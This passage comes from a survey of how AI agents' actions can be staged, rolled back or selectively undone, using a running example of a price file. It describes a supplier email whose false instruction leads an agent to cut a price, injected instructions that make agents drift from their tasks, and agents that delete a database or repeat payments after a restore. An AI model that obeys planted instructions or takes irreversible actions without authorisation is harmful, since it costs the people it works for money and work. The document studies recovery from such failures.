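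4. It records which earlier results led to each change or message.
5. When the task is ready to commit, it checks the whole chain against its rules. It then releases the changes and messages, or discards them all. It can also hold an action for a person to approve.

Checking the whole chain of steps can reveal problems that checking each step separately would miss. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and drafts a Slack message from the summary. Each step looks routine, but together they could send the key to people who shouldn't have it.

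Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that they built to contain risks of this kind. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, and Cordon stopped all 45. This result is little evidence of how Cordon would handle unfamiliar risks, because the workflows covered five types of risk that match what Cordon looks for, such as deleting many files at once. None involved an ordinary file edit with a plausible but false number.

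In rollback tests, Cordon discarded staged changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly in all 15 trials. Because Git doesn't track every file, its restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the task couldn't continue in any trial. Resetting the project and deleting untracked files worked in 12 of 15 trials, but failed in the task that changed file permissions because Git doesn't fully record them.

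Cordon either rejects tools that can't provide a description of what they affect or records them as outside its protection. It can't automatically undo an email after releasing it, but it keeps a record for whoever has to compensate for its effects, and an identifier that helps avoid sending the same email twice after a crash.

### Undoing one early action alone

These systems were built mainly to cancel recent work, but the price example requires undoing one early action and keeping what followed. This is difficult in a system like Planarian, which undoes database calls in exact reverse order because each saved value describes the state just before its own call.

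Suppose one call changes B from 40 to 4 and a later call raises all prices by 10 percent, so that B becomes 4.40. Planarian has saved 40 for the first call and 4 for the second. Undoing both in reverse order takes B back to 4 and then to its correct starting price of 40. If somebody undoes only the first call by writing back its saved value, B also becomes 40, but this loses the 10 percent rise, which should have made the price 44. To reach 44, the repair has to undo both calls and then run the price rise again, as Retro's repair loop would.

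Planarian has no step that reruns the calls worth keeping, so in the price example, going back to before 09:00 would also undo the correct change to C.

Planarian's guarantee also assumes that nobody else changes the parts of the database that the agent can read or change. Suppose the prices are in a shared database, and at 10:00 Maria corrects a price from 4 to 42. Her change doesn't pass through the agent's proxy, so Planarian has no record of it, and a rollback would overwrite her 42 with the saved 40. The assumption is reasonable for a test database that only the agent uses, but not for a company's live price list.

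| System | State it covers | Can it undo one early action alone? | Does it allow for other writers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEx | web services, databases, files in one folder | sometimes, by running that action's inverse, but without checking for later changes | only by making them wait during an open database transaction |
| CoAgent | anything its registered tools can change | not directly; it also undoes later-ranked changes to the same object, then reapplies them or asks their agents to retry | yes, for agents that use its tools |
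| Atomix | anything its tool adapters cover | only before commit, and only if the action has its own transaction | yes, for agents that use its adapters |
| Cordon | files, commands and outside actions that pass through it | no; before commit, it discards the whole task | partly; it locks files while committing changes to them |
| Planarian | files and programs in a sandbox, and SQL databases | no; it undoes everything since the restore point | no; it assumes there are none |

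None of the five systems was tested on a mistake that people had built on for hours. Atomix and CoAgent come closest to handling shared work, but only when the other writers are agents using the same system. Neither detects changes that a colleague makes to the file in an ordinary program.

Backup companies claim to offer something closer to what the price example needs. Rubrik's *When AI Agents Go Awry* (2025) announced Agent Rewind, which the company says records every agent action, traces it back to the original prompt and lets the user undo unwanted changes. One of Rubrik's examples is a quoting agent that breaks the link between a deal and a customer's account, which nobody notices until later. The announcement also describes returning to "a safe and recent recovery point", which sounds more like a full rollback of the affected data. It doesn't explain what happens to work done after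 that point, and it includes no measurements. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the product since. *Commvault Unveils Recovery Studio, Expands AgentRecover For AI Recovery* (Kovar, 2026) reports on a rival's expanded product for recovering from AI failures.

### How many tool actions can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes five classes of action, based on what can be done about an action after it succeeds. Waghmare and Sufi also published a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software.

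| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing | act freely | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | putting back the exact earlier state | act, then notify the user | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | a known further action with a limited cost | ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
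| R4, irreversible | no recovery is possible | never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 (57 percent) are in the irreversible class, R4. That figure is probably higher than the share of real actions that nobody can undo. The registry classifies a tool by its broadest possible effect, so a tool that can run any database update is R4 even though some of its updates are easy to reverse by restoring a saved value. The count also weights rarely used tools the same as those that agents call every minute.

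R1 requires that the system saved the complete earlier state, that whoever is acting already has permission to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A saved copy of a price file therefore isn't enough if a customer has already received a quote based on it.

The registry's labels are still drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools with help from an AI model and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings, about 51 percent, matched the registry. Sufi rated another 67 tools as harder to undo than their labels indicated, and 6 as easier. The disagreement was greatest over exact restoration. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable in the registry, but Sufi put only 2 tools in that class.

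The match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because the review wasn't independent. Sufi is a coauthor, and for 139 of the ratings he approved the AI model's suggestions in batches. Some suggestions were wrong, and others differed from the registry because the review counted possible notifications to outsiders, which the registry ignores when they are incidental. Still, a coauthor's review agreed with the registry only about half the time, so the labels aren't yet reliable enough to use for deciding which actions an agent may take without asking.

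Testing an undo is more informative than debating how to classify it. The registry classifies saving a version in Git as restorable. In tests, the documented undo usually worked, but in both cases with an unfinished merge, it lost the record of that merge. Waghmare and Sufi also tested restoring a file after someone else had edited it, and putting back the old copy erased that person's work.

The suggested rules would also interrupt people often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded attack-free runs using a version of the rules that asks before any action in R2 to R4 and applies extra checks to outgoing data. It would have paused 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. People who approve that many requests may stop reading them closely, and staging would then protect less in practice than in tests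 where the approver is always right.

### Applying this to the wrong price and the sent quote

Staging would have prevented most of the damage if somebody had checked the agent's changes between 09:05 and noon. The reviewer could have rejected the change to B and approved the change to C, if the system allowed a separate decision on each. B would have stayed at 40, and the noon script would have calculated the right total of 465.

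Staging can also introduce errors. If nobody had reviewed the changes by noon, the script would have read the old prices for both items and returned 460, the same slightly low total as after a full rollback. The customer would have received a wrong quote because a correct change was still waiting for approval.

If the reviewer had approved both changes, the repair at 14:00 would need an inverse operation, which changes B from 4 back to 40 and leaves the new price of C and Maria's item D in place. The inverse is safe only if B is still 4, since any other value means someone has changed it again. It also requires the saved value of 40, which a system no longer has if it deletes its undo data at commit.

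Sending the quote can't be undone. An outbox could have held it at 12:05, but the person approving it would have seen a total of 105 and might not have known it should be 465. Cordon's record of where the total came from would help only if the price change was part of the same task, or if the record continued from one task to the next. Otherwise, the quote would look correct because the script that produced it worked correctly.

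Once the email has gone out, the repair has to compensate for it, and the order of the steps affects what the customer receives. A system that works backwards through its log, as WSO2's does, would withdraw the quote and then restore the price. The customer would get a cancellation and then, if somebody remembered to send one, a new quote. A repair that works forwards can restore the price, rerun the script and send one message explaining that the total is 465, not 105. That message is better for the customer, but somebody still has to write it once the new total has been calculated.

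Damage confinement could have limited the loss without anyone detecting the false instruction. If the agent had needed approval to change a price by more than 20 percent, the price service would have blocked the cut from 40 to 4 and still allowed the rise from 12 to 13. A false price of 33 would have passed. It would have cost the company 70 on this order instead of 360, but it would have been harder to notice.

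## Running model steps again when the output may differ

Once a repair has restored the price of B and rerun the noon script, it reaches the 12:05 quote, which a model wrote. Retro's method assumes that an action gives essentially the same result when it runs again, but a model may produce a different output. A repair system for agents therefore has to determine when it can avoid rerunning the model and how to proceed when it can't.

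### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one, usually by sampling, which means choosing at random with likelier tokens favoured. An operator can turn sampling off by setting the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token.

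Answers can still vary at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason that servers give varying answers at temperature zero.

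The numerical differences are tiny and matter only when the top tokens are nearly tied, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. But a single near tie can change the rest of an answer, because the model then continues from different text. Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers produced with and without batching and found that most pairs differed again almost immediately after the first difference.

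Variation in output matters more in longer tasks. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5 percent. Agents run for many rounds, so they have more chances to diverge. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 82 engineering tasks three times each under eight different set-ups, all at temperature zero. In 25 percent of cases, at least one of the three runs succeeded and at least one failed. That figure covers every source of variation, including the tools and the timing of file operations, so rounding accounts for only part of it.

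Different hardware also rounds differently. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found another cause unrelated to arithmetic. One model's prompt template inserts the current date, so supposedly identical requests contained different text if a test ran past midnight. In one comparison, this alone made up to 37.6 percent of prompts appear to diverge. A repair nearly always runs later than the original work, so it would have the same problem unless the harness resends the exact saved text.

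Finally, the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model. Then no setting can reproduce the original answer, and the log may hold the only copy.

### The cost of repeatable answers

Server software can remove the effect of batching by always adding numbers in the same order. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on SGLang, a widely used serving program. With 11 requests running together, the server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole server slowed to 415 tokens per second.

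Three systems from 2026 reduce this cost:

- LLM-42 generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size and discards whatever doesn't match. Only requests that need repeatable answers incur the extra work, and more than half of those need no correction.
- CoRun, described by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, processes each new prompt alone and pads all later batches to the same size. One generation step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 88.4 for the fixed-order method and 19.4 with no guarantee.
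- Detent keeps the server's fast routines but fixes the settings that the server would otherwise choose according to the batch. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two common serving programs.

Speed is therefore no longer a serious obstacle, but CoRun's guarantee holds only while the model, hardware, software and number format stay the same. Cooper and colleagues obtained identical results for a model's main calculations on three generations of Nvidia chips, so that part of the work can move between those chips. A company that runs an open model on its own machines could keep the other conditions fixed, but one that rents a model depends on the provider to offer repeatable answers and keep the old version available.

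### When a repair needs the model at all

If a repair leaves a step's context unchanged, it can reuse the model's output from the log. Running the model again would at best produce the same text. Reuse works even if the original output was random or the model no longer exists, so repeatable answers are less useful for repair.

If the repair has changed the context, the log has no output to reuse. The agent wrote its quote after reading a total of 105, and it has never been run with a total of 465. A deterministic model would produce the same output every time for the new total, but that output could still be wrong. If it offers an unauthorised discount because the total is higher, it will do so on every attempt. Somebody still has to judge whether the new output is acceptable.

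Determinism makes it easier to test whether an input influenced an output. If a deterministic model no longer sets C to 13 after the repair removes the supplier's email, removing the email must have caused the change, rather than chance. But removing any text shifts the probabilities slightly, so the model can switch between two nearly tied outputs even if what the email said was irrelevant.

Determinism would also stop an agent from sending endless corrections in a system like Aire. If the model isn't deterministic, a repair system can get much the same protection by saving each regenerated output and reusing it whenever the same context recurs.

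Within a session, reuse usually stops at the first changed step, because everything the model reads or writes stays in the context for later rounds. Suppose each regenerated step leads to the same action as before 98 percent of the time. The chance that 20 steps all match is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. About one session in three would contain at least one new action, and other people's work may depend on the action it replaced.

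Running the model again without the email can still have the same effects outside the session. If the new output also changes C to 13, later programs that read only C don't need to run again, even though the agent's context is different from that point on.

### Trying the original choice first

Retro had a simpler version of this problem with the command that creates user accounts. The user number it gave Alice depended on whether the attacker Eve's account existed. For example, if Eve had number 1001 and Alice 1002, rerunning the command without Eve's account might give Alice 1001. Retro would then have to rerun everything Alice had done since logging in.

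Kim and colleagues solved this by having the repair first try to create Alice's account with her original number. Retro reruns the full command only if that fails. Alice keeps 1002 as long as it is still free, and her later work stays as it was. Either number would have been legitimate, but keeping the original causes less disruption.

A repair system can likewise keep many of an agent's original choices. File names, reference numbers and the wording of an email are often arbitrary, and changing them during a repair creates work for no benefit. But the system needs a way to test whether the original choice is still valid. For a user number, it can check whether anyone else has that number. A price is much harder to test, because 4 is a valid number to put in a price file even when it is the wrong price.

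A better test for a price is whether a legitimate request supports it. The owner's request contains the figure 13, so the repair can keep the edit to C. No legitimate request supports the edit to B, so the repair should not keep it.

### A decision procedure for affected steps

These points suggest a procedure for each model step, in the order in which the steps originally happened:

1. **Reuse.** Compare the exact context with the recorded one. If they match, reuse the recorded output.
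2. **Keep the original if it is still right.** If the context has changed, check the original action against a fixed rule, a calculation or a legitimate request. If it passes, keep it.
3. **Regenerate.** Otherwise, ask the model again with the repaired context, and hold back any tool call that would change something.
4. **Compare the meaning.** Check whether the new action has the same target, recipient and amount as the original, ignoring differences in wording, times and reference numbers. If it matches and is acceptable, keep the original effect and don't run the action again.
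5. **Replace or ask.** If the actions differ, replace the original automatically only when its effect is inside the repaired system and easy to reverse, and a fixed rule allows the new action. Otherwise, ask a person.

The repair should also require human input if several regenerated outputs differ in an important way, or if the new action has no counterpart in the original history.

If a step's output is a structured tool call, a program can compare the original and the new version field by field. Comparing two emails requires a person or another model, and a model can miss a small change that matters, such as "from 465" instead of "465".

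### The 12:05 quote with a total of 465

Suppose the owner had told the agent to send the customer a quote once the total was ready. The agent handled this in a separate session that never contained the supplier's email.

| Step at 12:05 | What the repair changes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks to read the total | nothing | reuse the recorded request |
| The tool returns the total | 465 instead of 105 | read it again |
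| The agent writes the quote | the context now contains 465 | regenerate it, because the original amount is wrong |
| The email goes out | the customer already has a quote for 105 | hold the new email and ask a person |

The regenerated email should have the same recipient, items and delivery terms as the original, and its amount should be 465. A program can check all of these if the harness stores them as separate fields. If the agent adds a discount or asks the customer for a deposit, that is a new business decision, and the owner should make it.

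The repair could also follow Retro's example and keep the original email, changing only the amount. This preserves the wording that the customer has already seen. But the email might include a sentence such as "this is well below our usual price", which the agent wrote only because the total was so low. Somebody would therefore have to read the whole message before sending it.

Even a perfect regenerated quote is the wrong email to send, because the customer needs a correction to the original email. The company can keep the regenerated quote in its records as the correct version. To draft the correction, the agent needs a different context that includes the original email and the fact that the customer received it.

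### Payments repeated after a restore

A rerun can also repeat an action that should happen only once. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that used reference numbers to detect duplicate payments. The agent was Claude Code running Qwen3-32B. After the agent made a payment, the test restored it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. In all 10 trials, the agent paid again with a new reference number, and the bank accepted it as a separate payment. In 10 trials without a restore, the agent never paid twice.

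This small test used one model and no real bank, so it doesn't show how often duplicate payments happen in practice. They can happen outside this test, though, because the restored agent has no record of the payment, and the bank's safeguard works only if a repeated request carries the same reference number as the first.

If the payment step's context hasn't changed, the repair could avoid the problem by reusing the request and the bank's reply recorded in the log. If it had to contact the bank again, it could try the original reference number first, much as Retro does with Alice's user number. That wouldn't be enough if the repair had changed the amount, because the new request would no longer repeat the old one.

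Zheng and colleagues propose a replay-or-fork rule for these cases. Their design, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times. There are two main outcomes:

- **Replay.** If the new call means the same as the old one, ACRFence returns the recorded response and doesn't run the call.
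- **Fork.** If the meaning differs, for instance because the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call and shows the agent what it did before. The call can go ahead only as part of an explicitly new branch of the history.

Under this rule, ACRFence would block the new quote because the amount had changed from 105 to 465. That would stop an unexplained second quote from reaching the customer, but it wouldn't produce the correction.

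Zheng and colleagues didn't implement the rule, so nobody knows how reliable it is. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call and that an attacker could mislead it. The model could also mistake a legitimate call for a repeat. For example, if a company owes a supplier 500 for each of two invoices, a comparison based only on the recipient and the amount could treat the second payment as a repeat of the first.

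Tests have shown that a restore can make an already used approval available to the agent again. An approval in the agent's restored context therefore isn't enough to authorise an action during a repair. A service can prevent reuse by keeping its own record of which approvals have been used.

Some repeated actions come from the software, not the model. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five agent frameworks continue after an interruption. The main tests didn't call a language model, so varying model output couldn't have caused the repeats. CrewAI reran completed work, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph avoided repeats after planned pauses but not after crashes. The documentation for LlamaIndex Workflows tells developers to make earlier work safe to run again.

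Khan also returned to a recorded decision point in LangGraph and supplied a different answer. LangGraph saved the new answer but never used it. This would be a serious fault in a repair, where an administrator might return to such a point to change a "yes" to a "no".

### Restoring the log up to a chosen point

AgentRewind combines reuse and regeneration. It records each model call and tool call, and the state of the project's files before and after each one. An agent that gets stuck can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the agent's context and files to that checkpoint. It takes all the earlier model outputs and tool results from the log, so it does not repeat any payment or email from before the checkpoint. It adds the note to the context, and the model generates everything after that point afresh.

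Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4. Each task had 5 to 12 requirements, and after each failed submission a checking program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
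| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Without the note, AgentRewind did worse than carrying on, most likely because an agent with no memory of its mistake tends to repeat it. Restoring the files but leaving the failed attempt in the context gave little improvement over carrying on.

One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent correctly repaired a software library, then ran a cataloguing program with a wrong setting that overwrote six test files. Starting over recovered the files but lost the repairs, and none of the 26 new attempts met every requirement. AgentRewind returned to just before the cataloguing step, which restored the files and kept the repairs. The agent then completed the task.

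AgentRewind discards everything the agent did after the checkpoint, including correct work such as the edit to C, so this isn't selective repair. It restores only files in the project folder, so an email sent after the checkpoint stays sent. Unless the note mentions that email, the agent may send another.

AgentRewind also depends on a checking program to detect problems, and the edit to B raised no error. If the agent still believed the supplier's false instruction when it wrote the note, the note could carry that instruction into the restored context.

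### When the model makes the same mistake again

A model that caused harm may cause it again when its steps are rerun, especially if the cause is still there. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, tested recovery from behavioural drift, meaning an agent's departure from its original task. They used a malicious instruction to cause this drift in 40 tasks in AppWorld, a collection of simulated everyday apps. In one set of tests, the instruction remained in the environment, for example in a mailbox that the agent would open again.

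A separate recovery model looked through the agent's steps to find where the drift began. It then rolled the conversation back to before that point and added a warning to ignore the source. The table shows the percentage of task goals the agent achieved.

| Agent's model | No attack | Attack, no recovery | Recovery by a small trained model | Recovery by the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
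| GPT-4o | 42.5 | 0 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.0 | 0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

With GPT-4o, recovery restored most or all of the lost performance. The weaker GPT-4o-mini often failed to use the warning. Both models are old, so current ones may do better. The sample is small. Without an attack, GPT-4o scored 35.3 percent in a related set of runs and 42.5 percent in this one, so differences of a few points mean little.

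El Hamraoui and colleagues didn't test a rollback without the warning, so the results don't show how much of the recovery came from the warning. The recovery model also received a suspected starting point for the drift, which a real repair would have to find. The agents had only read information while drifting. If an agent had changed anything, the system would have passed the case to a person instead of attempting a repair.

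If the input that caused the harm is known, a selective repair can do better than a warning. It can remove the supplier's email from the regenerated context and from the inbox the agent reads, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to ignore the email. The repair should keep a copy where the agent can't reach it, in case an investigator needs it later.

Removing an input doesn't help if the model misread a legitimate request, such as the one for 10 percent off B. The context before that mistake contains nothing false, so a repair that regenerates the step gives the model the same input again. A deterministic model run under the same conditions will repeat the mistake. A model with sampling might get it right, but several matching answers would be weak evidence that it had, because the same model may misread the request in the same way each time. It is safer for the owner to add a clarification,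 such as "the new price should be 36", before the repair runs the model again.

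## Keeping what people did after the agent acted

Even a repair that knows the right price of B can destroy other work when it writes that price into a file Maria has edited since. To count as selective, a repair has to meet three conditions:

- The effect of the bad action is gone.
- Later legitimate changes remain.
- Nothing else is different.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) scores undo methods by the same conditions. A method can easily meet one condition but fail another. A full rollback, for example, meets the first but fails the second.

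The second condition protects changes that did not depend on the bad action. The noon total was legitimate work, but it has to change because the script computed it from the false price.

### Why deleting the bad edit from the log fails

Baseline, a research platform by Edwards and Petricek (2025), stores a document as a history of operations, such as writing a value or inserting a row. They say undoing a past operation should intuitively give what "would have happened" without it, with every later operation still in place. The obvious method is to delete the operation from the history and replay the rest, but this has two problems.

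Later operations may depend on the deleted one. If the agent had created an item and Maria had then set its price, her edit would have no item to change. Collaborators may also have copies of the document with the old history, so the undo has to be sent to them as a new change that fits the current document.

Baseline therefore does the following:

1. It works out the inverse of the bad operation. For the 09:00 edit, this is "set B to 40". For a deleted row, it would be to put the row back in its place with its old contents.
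2. It carries the inverse forward past each later operation, adjusting it so that it still does the same thing. If someone has since turned each price into a list of prices, the inverse now writes 40 to the original entry in B's list. Rows have permanent identifiers, so the inverse also finds B if someone has moved it.
3. It applies the adjusted inverse to the current document as a new operation.

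If a later operation wrote to the same place, the undo keeps the later value. If Maria had set B to 42 at 11:00, undoing the agent's edit would change nothing, which is right if she took 42 from a supplier's invoice. But if she had raised every price by 10 percent, Baseline would record her change to B as writing 4.40. The undo would then keep 4.40, although the correct price is 44, because the rule doesn't check whether she started from a wrong value.

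Edwards and Petricek acknowledge that no objective test can show whether such rules preserve what a user intended. They call their own rules "worryingly complex and still incomplete".

### Three policies for the price file

Most tools have only saved versions of a file and no list of operations. They can still choose between three policies:

- **Restore the whole file** to its state just before the agent's edit.
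- **Restore it only if nobody has changed it since.** Otherwise, leave it for a person.
- **Use a three-way merge.** This compares the file as the agent left it with two other versions, the one from just before the agent's edit and the current one. The first comparison shows what to reverse, and the second shows what has happened since. If the changes don't overlap, the merge applies both. If they do, a person decides.

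In the price example, the reversal changes B from 4 to 40. The later work changes C from 12 to 13 and adds D. These changes affect different rows, so the merge can combine them.

The table also shows a variant in which Maria corrects B to 42 at 11:00, when she adds D.

| Policy | Maria only adds D | Maria also sets B to 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | B 40, C 12, D missing | B 40, C 12, D missing |
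| Restore only if unchanged | left alone: B 4, C 13, D 20 | left alone: B 42, C 13, D 20 |
| Three-way merge | B 40, C 13, D 20 | asks about B; meanwhile B 42, C 13, D 20 |
| Right result | B 40, C 13, D 20 | B 42, C 13, D 20 |

Leaving the file alone fails to repair it in the first case but is correct in the second, because Maria has already fixed the price. In the second case, the merge flags a conflict on B because 40 and 42 would both replace the same 4, and someone only has to confirm Maria's figure.

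Her correction would also have fixed the quote. The noon script would have calculated 10 × 42 + 5 × 13 = 485, and the customer would have received that figure. Restoring the whole file and rerunning the script would then lead the company to replace a correct quote with a wrong one of 460.

A three-way merge also works when an editor saves the whole file, a case in which Retro would report a conflict. The comparison shows that Maria didn't change B's row, even if her save contains the false price.

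Whether two edits conflict depends on the size of the units being compared, though. Text-merging tools such as Git usually treat edits to neighbouring lines as overlapping. If B and C were next to each other in the file, an ordinary text merge would probably stop for someone to resolve the conflict, while a merge that compares individual rows or cells would not.

### Tests with later edits to files and databases

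Waghmare and Sufi, who proposed the reversibility classes, tested these three policies in November 2026. They ran each policy in four scenarios, using four versions of a text file that differed only in their characters and line endings. The results, 48 observations in total, were the same for all four files.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
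|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | restored | restored | restored |
| Later edit to a separate paragraph | later edit lost | left for a person | agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Later edit to the same line | later edit lost | left for a person | left for a person |
| No saved copy available | agent's edit withheld | agent's edit withheld | agent's edit withheld |

These amount to a handful of distinct cases because the four files were so similar. The edits also happened one after another, so the tests don't cover Maria saving the file between the repair's check and its write, which could happen in an office.

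The same researchers tried undoing changes in SQLite, a widely used database program. An agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo removed the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that only compared those two states would have passed. When the researchers added a check for later changes, it stopped the undo, which kept the row but also left the agent's table in place.

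For a changed value, they used a conditional reverse update, which in the price example would be "set B to 40 if B is 4". It restored the old value when somebody had later edited another row, but changed nothing and kept the later value when somebody had edited the same row. Planarian, which assumes that nobody else writes to the data, has no such protection.

A conditional update checks the current value but not who wrote it. If the supplier had really cut the price to 4 and Maria had entered that figure herself, the command would overwrite her entry with 40. Comparing a version number that goes up with every write would avoid this.

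In Git, the documented way to undo an agent's saved version is to go back one version. When a colleague had saved another version on top, the command removed the colleague's version from the current history and left the agent's, although the colleague's file was still on disk. The undo command therefore has to specify which version to remove, because the latest one may be somebody else's.

### EvoUndo's tests of selective undo

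Sah and colleagues ran a larger test on agents that change their own harness, for example by adding a tool or altering a setting. In each of 300 tasks, one change altered the harness and a later, legitimate change followed. The method then had to undo only the earlier change. The researchers compared three methods:

- A full snapshot saves the entire state and puts all of it back.
- An effect-scoped snapshot saves and restores only the values that the earlier change touched.
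- EvoUndo has a model write a recovery program, which uses old values saved before the change.

In one set of tests, the later change affected a different part of the harness. In the other, it affected a different item within the same part, such as another entry in the same list.

| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
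| Effect-scoped snapshot | 300 of 300 (100%) | 159 of 300 (53%) |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 (81%) | 131 of 300 (44%) |

The full snapshot could not pass any task, because every task included a later change that it would erase. Effect-scoped snapshots scored perfectly because the test generator chose later changes that avoided everything the earlier change had touched, so restoring the old values could not disturb the later work.

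Both selective methods did much worse when the two changes shared a part of the harness. This can happen when, for example, both changes edit a list of steps that each request passes through. Suppose the list contains a login check and then a logger. The agent inserts a speed limiter at the front, and somebody later adds a cache at the end. Restoring the saved list removes the limiter but also the cache. Removing whatever is now at the front could remove the wrong item, because somebody may have inserted another one there. The undo has to identify the limiter itself, much as Baseline identifies rows.

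The price file has the same structure. A repair can keep C and D if it restores a snapshot of B's row, but it loses both if it restores a snapshot of the whole file, even though the file is the only object the agent touched.

EvoUndo never succeeded on a task where the effect-scoped snapshot failed. In a separate set of 600 tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b made a useful change in 478, but the undo it wrote failed the checks in 197 of those (41 percent). With a wider set of recovery commands and up to four attempts, it fixed 180 of the 197. Saving old values in small units is therefore the better choice wherever a system can do it. Sah and colleagues suggest that EvoUndo may be useful where direct restoration isn't possible, but they haven't shown that it does better there.

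Everything in these tests was held in one program's memory, and a generator made the later changes. The tests measure whether an undo leaves another change intact, but not whether a person's later decision still makes sense after the undo.

### Undo when several people and agents share a document

Common office software already has to handle several writers. Stewen and Kleppmann (2024) tested six shared editing programs in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*. In Google Sheets, Google Slides, Excel Online, PowerPoint Online and Figma, undo reverses the user's own latest edit and skips colleagues' edits elsewhere.

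If the pricing agent had its own account in one of the two spreadsheets, undoing its edits would keep Maria's item D. But undo works backwards through a user's edits, so somebody would have to undo the correct change to C before reaching B. Undo also restores the value from before the edit, so if Maria had since set B to 42, undoing the agent's edit would put back 40 and erase her correction. Baseline would keep 42. The sixth program, Miro, blocks undo when another user has changed the same item.

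Stewen and Kleppmann prefer the common behaviour because users find it predictable. That is reasonable when people undo their own edits and can see the result. But a repair made hours later may affect a cell nobody is watching, so it is safer to keep the later value and ask about it.

Coding tools with several agents have had more serious problems. A user of Cursor, the tool PocketOS was using when its database was deleted, reported that undoing one agent's changes in version 2.0.34 had undone the changes of every active agent, in the forum post *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*. Cursor replied that this looked like a "critical regression" and suggested a newer version.

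Another thread, *Cursor needs a clearer revert workflow, especially when using Multitask*, describes a similar loss caused by the tool's design. Cursor explained that each chat keeps snapshots of individual files, but all the chats work in the same project folder. Reverting one chat restores its copies of the files and overwrites anything other agents have since written to them. The company called this a known limitation and gave no date for a fix. It advised users to save versions in Git more often and to give parallel agents separate copies of the project. The user asked for a preview of overlapping edits before a revert, which would at least warn people before they lost work.

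These are individual reports, so they don't show how often work is lost. But the cause Cursor describes would affect a human colleague's edits in the same folder too. According to Bui, OpenDev's undo command also restores every file that differs from its snapshot, no matter who changed it.

### Cassette-Editor's shared history

*Cassette-Editor* (Zeng and Zhong, 2026) describes a video editor in which people and an agent share one edit history. Manual edits and the agent's edits use the same types of change, pass the same checks and enter the history as steps. A person or the agent can undo a step, regardless of who made it. If either then makes a new edit, the history branches and keeps the undone steps, so the user can return to them.

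The agent holds a write lease while it works, which gives it the sole right to save changes. The editor blocks manual edits during the lease. It also rejects any change from the agent that isn't based on the current version. This prevents conflicts but makes people wait. The agent took about a minute per request in the tests, but Maria couldn't wait for a pricing agent that worked all morning.

To revert one early step and keep the later ones, the agent reads the old values from the version before that step and writes them into the current document as a new change. In the price example, it would read 40 from the 08:00 version and write it into the current file, leaving C and D alone. The model still has to identify which later edits the change might affect.

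Zeng and Zhong tested an agent on four undo requests, three times each. One request was to undo a change to Part 2 of a film "but keep the two captions I added in Part 3 afterwards". The agent passed all 12 trials, while an agent with more basic tools passed 3.

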